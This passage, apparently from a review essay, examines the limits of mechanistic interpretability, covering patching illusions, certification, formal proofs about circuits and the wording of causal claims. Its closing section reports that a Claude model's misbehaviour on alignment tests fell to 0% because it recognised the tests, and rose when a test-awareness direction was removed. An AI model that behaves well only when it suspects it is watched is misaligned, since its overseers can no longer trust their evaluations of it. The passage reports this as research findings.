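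Such directions may be common. This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. An optimisation that selects only for the desired change in behaviour therefore has many of these dimensions available to combine with an unused pathway.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this interpretation of the cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this doesn't carry over to the real examples, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

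### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can combine ordinary values into an activation that the model never produces. Suppose the activations for one kind of input all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen with almost any shape. They also tested three common methods on real models, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

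If the difference between patched and natural activations doesn't affect later layers, the patched run still shows how those layers work. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which it does matter. They added the average difference between two classes, A and B, to activations from class B, and the network's decision changed to A. In one of the two cases they tried, the only active unit was one that never responds to real examples of A. The output matched the hypothesis, but the network produced it through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

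For methods that search for a direction to patch, the researchers propose adding a penalty when patched activations differ from natural ones that should have the same meaning. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. However, an activation close to the natural range can still trigger an unused pathway, and the researchers have no general way of telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. They recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge and repeating the test in different contexts. For frozen attention, measuring the divergence would mean comparing the activations at the altered step with those from ordinary additions.

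### Different explanations of the same results

Even if an intervention causes none of these problems, its result may fit several causal models. Identification means that the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer to the causal question. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that a given set of experiments can't distinguish.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with images of three coloured digits. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as below 5 or not. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were reddish and lower digits were greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same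 kind. But after a single digit was changed, their answers differed from the shape rule's 26% of the time because they had learned to use colour, which more images of the same kind would not have revealed.

The method starts with a set of candidate explanations. It picks an intervention for which they predict different results, discards those that predict the wrong result, and repeats this until no permitted intervention can distinguish those that remain. This took 13.6 image edits on average. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the network's response to all permitted interventions, to within a small tolerance. Several candidates may remain, and their predictions can still differ for interventions outside the permitted range.

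That condition is important. The researchers also built networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. All the candidates agreed about what the unit did, so the method gave no reason to test it. When the permitted interventions included changes to that unit and their size limit was at its highest, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

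The addition experiment could have failed in a similar way. If all the hypotheses had shared the assumption that the model reads only the nearest copy of a number, no experiment designed to choose between them would have changed both copies.

### A guarantee about the measurement

Asiaee addresses a more limited problem, which is whether a measured effect could be due to chance or to stopping the experiment at a convenient moment. Certified Interventional Fidelity requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions their claim covers and to use a score between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of tests n, a simple 95% margin around the average is

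√(ln 40 / 2n)

With 256 tests, this is about 8.5 percentage points. It would put the 21.1% from the addition experiment between about 13% and 30%, far below the 73.3% with frozen attention.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they seem convincing, which makes the simple margin too narrow. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. These are wider at first, but in these experiments a version that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler version. It took 357 runs to certify that the circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 95% of the behaviour, and 840 to certify the same for three heads.

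The method also lets researchers sample more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results. If one type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population but 40% of the sample, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter.

The guarantee applies only to the stated interventions. For one compressed image classifier, agreement with the original network was 98.4% when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be correct, so the explanation has no single fidelity score. Asiaee says that the method solves the estimation problem but not the identification problem. It could give a precise interval for the effect of frozen attention without showing whether the model ever works that way on its own.

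### What scale adds

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can test each one in an afternoon. Because backup heads can take over when another head is removed, the researcher may also need to test heads together. There are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about 13 million pairs. Choosing experiments carefully helps, but not in every case. Khanzadeh and colleagues show that deciding whether an experiment within a given resource limit can separate two explanations is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case.

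Testing every head also assumes that heads are the right units. In the networks that Khanzadeh and colleagues audited, a single unit represented each digit. Large language models spread information over many neurons, so a researcher first has to find the direction that represents, say, the running total. A successful search is weaker evidence when the search method is more flexible. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and others that a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping can align almost any causal model with a network. Restricting the search to simple directions reduces the risk of a false match, but it misses mechanisms that don't have that form.

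Long traces are harder to intervene on. The addition traces had a fixed format, which let the researchers compare the same step in 256 problems. A free-form trace of several thousand tokens may state a value ten times in different words, and if an edit misses one of them, the model can still use the original value. Researchers who change an early step must also decide what to do with the text that follows. Leaving it in place creates a contradiction that the model can react to, while having the model rewrite it may change the direction of the reasoning.

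If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outside researchers can't patch its activations, and they may not be able to edit its trace either. Joshi and colleagues compare such limits to trying to tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking at them and weighing them, when it takes a magnet to find the difference. Researchers can study an open model instead, but the private model may not share its mechanisms. When Kang and colleagues repeated their single edits on a small DeepSeek model, with a different prompt and trace format, its steps followed the altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B's did.

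## Why formal proof does not yet reach large models

Every experiment so far tests a model on a sample of inputs, and the model might behave differently on an input that nobody tried. Statistical guarantees such as Asiaee's limit the error in an average but allow exceptions, which a formal proof would rule out. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks and for parts of somewhat larger ones, but not for how a large model reasons.

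### What a proof would cover

A provable claim about a circuit might take this form:

for every input x in D, the outputs of the circuit and the model differ by at most δ

Researchers specify the set D in advance. It can be a list of prompts or the infinitely many points within a small distance of some image. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample in D. If it finds one, the claim is false, and if it can rule one out, the claim holds throughout D. Often it can do neither, because it runs out of time or its approximations are too rough.

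A claim can pass every test and still be false. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a short program written to describe a circuit that closes quotation marks agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset. The verifier then found a three-symbol input for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one.

### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

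A verifier can't run a network on infinitely many inputs, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and a small network computes

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5. Going by those ranges alone, y could be anywhere from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 1 − 0 = 1. But y always lies between 0 and 0.5, because it equals x until x reaches 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. The calculated range is correct but too loose to prove that y is never negative, because it allows a = 0 and b = 0.5 at the same time, which would require x to be both 0 and 1.

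We can prove the claim by splitting the range of x at 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then b is 0 and y lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, then a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, so y is at least 0. But GPT-2 Small represents each token with 768 numbers, and splitting the range of each one in half would produce 2⁷⁶⁸ cases, a number with 232 digits.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose one layer replaces two numbers u and v with their sum and difference, and the next layer turns these back into u and v:

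s = u + v, d = u − v

u = (s + d)/2, v = (s − d)/2

If u and v start between −1 and 1, they are still between −1 and 1 after two layers. A verifier that tracks only ranges will put s and d between −2 and 2, and therefore u and v between −2 and 2 as well. The range doubles with every further pair of layers:

| Layers | True range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
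| 12 | −1 to 1 | −64 to 64 |
| 24 | −1 to 1 | −4,096 to 4,096 |

When the second layer undoes the first, combining the two avoids the problem. In real networks, the activation functions between layers usually prevent combining them. Better verifiers track some of the relationships between numbers, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Understanding a network's mechanism can make a proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it,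 and copies what it attends to.

The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could check them all. They then wrote shorter proofs by relying on the explanation and assuming the worst case for everything it left out. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly affects the model, so one proof covers only the worst order.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
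|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding ranges | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs can't establish that accuracy. The cruder method in the last row combines the worst values of two terms even though no single input can produce both, as with a and b in the small network above.

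Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to score the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation. Understanding the mechanism helps researchers find a short proof, but the theorem itself is about accuracy, so a model that worked differently could also satisfy it.

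Small errors were the main difficulty. Gross and colleagues could approximate a product of four matrices well, but when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of the four errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, many true statements about large models may have no short proof.

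### Circuits that provably match small image classifiers

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit matches the network it comes from. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both the same image. A verifier then looks for any image within a small distance of the original that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. Starting from the whole network, they remove one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

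The usual method tests each removal on sample images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits it found stayed within the limit throughout the neighbourhood. On TaxiNet, a set of runway images, only 9.5% did. All the circuits from the proof-based method stayed within the limit, because the method guarantees it, and they were only slightly larger (19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10). But the proof-based method took about 50 minutes to find each CIFAR-10 circuit, while the usual method took a quarter of a second.

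A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these to zero or to their average value, and the choice can affect the result. Hadad and colleagues instead proved that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every set of values those components can take when the input is an image in the neighbourhood. Each proof took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

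All of these networks are small image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that verifiers are still too limited for the most advanced models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a discovery method finds stays stable when the dataset changes within stated limits, though that circuit may still capture only part of the computation.

### Rebuilding a GPT-2-sized model

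Somani proved several properties of a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2 Small, but had to change the model first. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. Somani trained a variant of the model with simpler attention and activation functions and removed all 25 of its normalisation steps, which barely affected its ability to predict text. Somani then replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs, so that fixed rules determine which token each head reads. Finally, Somani froze the rest of the model and trained only the parts that carry information into and out of the new heads.

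The final circuit has just three edges. Information goes from the input tokens to the first feed-forward block, then to one program head, then to the output. For 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that:

- the circuit always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program
- changing irrelevant parts of the prompt never changes the choice
- removing any one of the three edges changes the choice on some prompts (640 of them for each edge)
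- changing each number in the final vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The whole check took 67 seconds. As Somani points out, running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish the first property. The last property covers infinitely many vectors, so testing can't establish it.

Somani built this circuit because searching for one had failed. Circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them made mistakes on new ones. The best small circuit for quotation marks had 17 edges and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the same logic with different symbols, yet the only circuit that made no mistakes contained all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". The proof doesn't show that the original model closes quotations in this way, and Somani reports that the claim fails on an input outside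 the 1,280 prompts.

### Certifying attention near a single input

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved something narrower about ordinary pretrained models. They start with an observation about one input, such as which token a head attends to most, and try to prove that it still holds when every number in the input vectors changes by up to ε.

Certification can separate heads that otherwise look similar. Earlier research had found two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to the previous mention of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. With ε = 0.0005, they could certify one head's attention on every sentence but the other's on only one sentence. With ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

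If certification fails, either the attention really can change or the bounds are too loose. To tell how often each happens, the researchers also searched for changes that would shift the attention. The true share of stable cases should lie between the two percentages in each row:

| Model and layer | ε | Certified as stable | Search found no counterexample | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
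| GPT-2 Small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 Small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 Medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

In GPT-2 Small, the gap grows from 2.5 percentage points at the first layer to 30 at the second. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, the gap is 50 points, even though ε is smaller.

The neighbourhoods are also tiny, covering changes of only 0.001 to 0.002. The researchers estimate that this is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the neighbourhood contains no other sentence. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. This is weaker than a strict proof, although the researchers found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 trials. They also have a strict bound, but it is much looser.

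### One layer at a time in larger models

The most ambitious work from late 2026 covers models with about a billion weights, but only by treating each layer separately. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations, and transcoders, which use the same kind of features to approximate its feed-forward blocks. They proved limits on how far these approximations can differ from the real model when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Most of the results are for GPT-2, but the method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B.

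The proven bounds on error were large, especially in later layers. This was partly because the bounds were loose, but the researchers also found actual inputs with large errors in those layers. Retraining one autoencoder to lower the verifier's bound reduced it by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would remain among the strongest under any choice of synonyms. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases after a single synonym replacement.

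Each layer's proof would have to cover everything the previous layer can produce for these results to become a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff instead based each layer's input range on sampled activations, because ranges carried forward from the original sentence often became too loose to be useful. In their example from layer 6 of GPT-2, the proof would need to cover a range about five times larger.

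### Attention, normalisation and long traces

Attention is particularly hard to bound because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose a query is 1 + e and a key is 1 − e, where e lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − e², which lies between 0.75 and 1. A verifier that uses only the range of each number, 0.5 to 1.5, will put the product between 0.25 and 2.25, a range eight times as wide. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the product as a polynomial in the changes to the input.

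They also use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, a head gives 0.5 to 0.7 of its attention to one token, 0.3 to 0.5 to a second and 0.2 to 0.4 to a third. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5, but that would leave nothing for the third, which always gets at least 0.2. The first token therefore always gets the most attention, by at least 0.2.

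Normalisation makes formal proof harder because it divides a vector by the spread of its own values. If the calculated range for the spread comes close to zero, the range for the result becomes enormous. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by using the fact that a normalised vector has a fixed length. Somani removed normalisation altogether, but an exact description of GPT-2's attention was still too complex for the verifier, so programs had to replace the attention heads.

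Reasoning traces add a further difficulty. All of these language-model results concern a single pass through the model, which produces at most one token, while a 500-token trace takes 500 passes. Whenever the bounds leave two possible next tokens, the verifier has to follow both, so 20 such points in a trace lead to more than a million possible traces. Checking every prompt instead is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

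### What "follows a template" would mean in a theorem

Even with a perfect verifier, researchers would need a precise statement to prove. For the quotation-mark task, Somani had to specify the prompts, the two possible answers, which changes to a prompt count as irrelevant, where and how much the vectors may vary, and what happens when someone removes an edge. Those choices were fairly easy because a short program can determine the correct mark.

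The claim "The model reasons by following a template" is much harder to define precisely. The imitation count of Yang and colleagues is precise, so a verifier could in principle prove that a model's traces pass it on every question in a list. But the theorem would be about the text of the traces, not about how the model reaches its answers, and even a trace that says only "The answer is 39" might pass.

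A better candidate would describe an intervention:

for every question in D and every permitted value v, if someone changes the result of step k to v, the model's next result is the one that v implies

In the addition experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, changing one copy of a number usually did not change the result, but changing both copies did in every trace the researchers tested. Whether the statement is true therefore depends on how the theorem defines "changes the result." The theorem would also have to specify which traces count as following the template and whether the model may reach the same answer by another route. Researchers could reasonably choose differently and end up with different theorems. A verifier can check any of them, but it can't determine which one people mean when they say that a model follows a template.

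### A proven circuit may not be the only one

Proving that a circuit matches a model also doesn't prove that the model works that way. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts, and its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

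The symbol ⊕ means "1 if exactly one of the two is 1". Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. Part 1 alone gives the same output, and so do parts 2 and 4 together. A verifier would confirm that both circuits match the network on every input, even though they share no parts. Asking for the smallest circuit would select part 1, but the network computes all six parts.

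Trained networks have the same ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits in a small network could reproduce its behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons into the two-step question from a question whose answer was the intermediate one, such as Simba. In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one.

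Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For some of the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores of the two answers and did not check the text that each subset produced. Alternatives may also exist outside the 12 neurons.

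Somani's model also has a second route. With the two attention heads from the original circuit switched off, the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The proof about the three-edge circuit remains valid, but it doesn't cover this other route. To prove that a set of heads is the only one that works, a researcher would have to rule out every other set, and 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world language models, and they test their own method on artificial models whose circuits are known in advance.

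### Why software is easier

Proving properties of ordinary software has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). People don't need to trust the model that writes such proofs because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

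The libraries also came with fuzz tests, which provided something close to a specification. These tests feed a program many unusual inputs and watch for crashes, so the statement to prove was that no crash can occur. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the claim that, from 239 starting points, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB, within a model of a particular processor and operating system. This claim is precise and useful, but it doesn't mean that the libraries give correct results.

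Programmers also divide code into functions, so a verifier can often prove an exact fact about one function and use it to check the next. For example, if a function always returns a position inside a list, later code can safely read from that position. Nobody has designed the layers of a language model to provide such guarantees, so the verifier can usually carry forward only ranges of possible values, which become less precise at every step.

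AI can also write proofs about neural networks. Ladner and Althoff used AI to put their own proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. This makes mistakes in the theory behind their method less likely, but it doesn't make the ranges tighter. Writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude had a precise statement to prove and a published human proof to work from, but neither exists for the claim that a large model reasons by following a template.

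AI may still find better ways to calculate ranges, or explanations that lead to shorter proofs, and a proof checker would make them safe to use. That would help wherever a short proof exists. But if Gross and colleagues are right that errors in a network often cancel for no simple reason, some true claims about large models will still require too much computation to prove, however good the proof-writer is.

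## How strongly to word a mechanistic claim

Nobody can yet prove how a large model reasons, so researchers have to fit their wording to incomplete evidence. Two checks of published papers, both from 2026, suggest that researchers often claim more than their methods show or leave out the assumptions their claims depend on. Both checks have weaknesses.

### Verbs that claim more than the method shows

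Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models and gave each claim two scores from 1 to 3, based on Pearl's levels. One score was for the method, with probing at 1 and patching or ablation at 2. The other was for the wording, with "is decodable from" at 1, "mediates" at 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" at 3. They then calculated

gap = max(0, wording score − method score)

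If researchers patch some attention heads and call them "the circuit" for a behaviour, the gap is 1, because patching doesn't rule out other circuits. If they train a probe and report that the model "encodes" sentiment, the gap is 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, and 23 of these had a gap of 2. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

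Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus, then repeated the scoring from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and Opus found only 42% this time. Agreement about the wording fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The result also depends on how one reads a few common verbs. "Encodes" scored 3 in the audit, but a checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which is level 1. Under the checklist, the paper with the sentiment probe has no gap. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from". When they recoded 12 claims that had a gap only because of such conventions, the share fell to 47%. The audit also ignored hedges, so "may encode" scored the same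 as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how readers could take the claims, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions needed for their evidence to support a causal claim. One coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them.

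Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and again found no dedicated section. Lin and Liu consider the absence of such sections their most robust result, but coders who read only abstracts could hardly have found a section in the main text. Only the ten-paper audit is evidence on this point, and Lin and Liu say it is too small and selective to show how common the omission is.

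The two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise, but an unclear coding rule would have produced the same disagreement.

They also counted papers that offered a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. Five of the ten papers did this, as did either 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on the method for settling disagreements between coders.

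### Why a good score doesn't identify a mechanism

Lin and Liu call such a score a validation metric. It measures what happened in a test, such as how much of a behaviour a patch restored. Identification also requires assumptions that rule out other explanations of that result, and these differ between methods:

| Method | What researchers usually report | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
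| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch doesn't work through a normally unused pathway, and the parts they found include every route |
| Steering with an autoencoder feature | Strengthening the feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own units and don't split into smaller ones |
| Matching a network to a simple causal model | The two respond alike when researchers swap activations | The search found a real match and didn't create one |
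| Probing with ablation | How far removing a property changes behaviour | The property is concentrated in the part they removed, and they removed all of it |

In GPT-2 Small, copying three attention heads restored almost as much of a behaviour as copying 13. Calling either set "the mechanism" requires an assumption about what else could have produced the same recovery, and a higher score would not remove the need for that assumption.

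Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics. Suppose a study finds that people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. To call the difference an effect of the course, an economist has to explain why the two groups are comparable, perhaps because a lottery decided who got a place. Critics can still dispute the claim, but they can see which assumption to challenge.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

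### The disclosure norm, item by item

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims. These requirements can be applied to the sentence "chain of thought works by pruning the decoding space", a blunt version of the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues.

1. The abstract states whether the claim is about a cause or an association. "Works by" is causal, but the correlation between template adherence and accuracy shows only an association.
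2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, which is the reason that the evidence can reveal a cause. One strategy would be to write the same worked solutions with and without the template and assign the two versions to questions at random.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each. To read the existing correlation causally, one would have to assume that borrowed prompts affect accuracy only through the template. One would also have to assume that the program marks an answer correctly whether or not the trace contains "the answer is".
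4. For each core assumption, the paper tests it, shows how the results would change without it, or states what finding would count against it. Marking the answers by hand would test the assumption about the program.
5. The paper discusses what remains of its conclusion if an assumption fails. If borrowed prompts also lower accuracy by demonstrating the wrong task, the correlation no longer shows how much the template contributes. It could still help someone guess which prompts will do badly.

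Following the norm takes little work compared with running new experiments, and it doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of causation. Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the section with stock phrases. Authors can also avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language, which Lin and Liu accept. A more serious limit is that authors can list only the assumptions they have noticed. For example, nobody could list the assumption that a patch doesn't work through an unused pathway until Makelov and colleagues discovered that it can.

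### How a mechanism might work and how it does

Even with disclosure, the word "pruning" doesn't specify what does the pruning. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver calls words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" filler terms when they name an activity without detailing it. They are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they give an illusion of understanding if people forget that they are placeholders. "Pruning" is a filler term until someone shows which parts of the model make which continuations less likely, and how the template causes this.

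The drop in entropy doesn't explain how the template improves accuracy. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 84% and 16%. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.45, but a model that always picks the most likely token, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, gives the same answer as before. Narrowing the probabilities at the answer token can improve that model's accuracy only if it changes which option is most likely. An explanation therefore has to show how the template makes the right answer the most likely one.

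Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts that could produce a behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. "How-plausibly" models fall between the two and fit what researchers already know about the parts.

Craver's main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. Their equations reproduced the electrical behaviour of a squid's nerve fibre, but they insisted they had not explained why the membrane's conductance changes. They had imagined "activation particles" moving within the membrane, and no such particles exist. The explanation came later, when researchers discovered ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. Researchers isolated and sequenced these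 channels, recorded from single ones, and altered them to see what changed.

That history suggests how to establish that a proposed part of a language model exists. Several independent methods should detect it, and changing it should change other things in predictable ways. It should also exist under ordinary conditions, which counts against any pathway that matters only when a patch pushes activations outside their normal range. An explanation should cover the cases where the behaviour fails, too. If pruning explains why chain of thought helps, it should also explain why writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag in the study by Lanham and colleagues.

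Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, notes surprisingly little agreement among philosophers on how to separate "how possibly" from "how actually". *How to Explain How-Possibly* sets a higher standard than Craver does, and argues that explaining how something is possible takes more than describing a way it might come about. By that standard, the pruning hypothesis may not yet be even a how-possibly explanation.

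### Wording the pruning claim for each kind of evidence

The sentence about pruning could take several forms, depending on what researchers have found:

| Evidence | Wording it would support |
|---|---|
| Adherence and accuracy rise together across a few prompts | "Prompts that produced more template-like traces also had higher measured accuracy on GSM8K." |
| Researchers compare prompts with and without worked solutions | "Worked solutions raise these models' accuracy on these questions." |
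| They vary the template but keep the topic and calculations the same | "Writing the worked solutions in this template raises accuracy by N points on these questions." |
| They also block the template's effect on which continuations are likely, and some of the gain disappears | "Part of the template's effect comes from making wrong continuations less likely." |
| They find the parts responsible and correctly predict what happens when they change or disable each one | "In this model, on these questions, the template raises accuracy partly through these parts." |
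| They also rule out other routes, within a stated range of alternatives | "In this model, on these questions, the template raises accuracy through these parts and not through the alternatives we tested." |

So far the evidence supports only the first two sentences. The second is a causal claim, which is justified because the researchers chose the prompts. Saying that worked solutions "are associated with" higher accuracy would understate what they found.

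None of the six versions is a claim about how chain of thought works in general. Such a claim would require evidence from many models and tasks, including reasoning models that write long traces without worked examples to copy.

### Success on a task as the test

Some researchers think the field should spend less effort on complete explanations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

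Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

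This approach still allows mechanistic claims, because a falsifiable prediction can serve as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Google DeepMind also reports learning more from a failed prediction than from months of reducing the approximation error of sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

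Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 95 of 100 lies in the test data include such an admission, but only 20 of 100 do in real use. The detector will catch 95% of lies in the test and 20% afterwards. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

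The result for Claude also depends on the assumption that subtracting the direction didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. If it did, the 8% doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random directions of the same size, which should not raise the rate.

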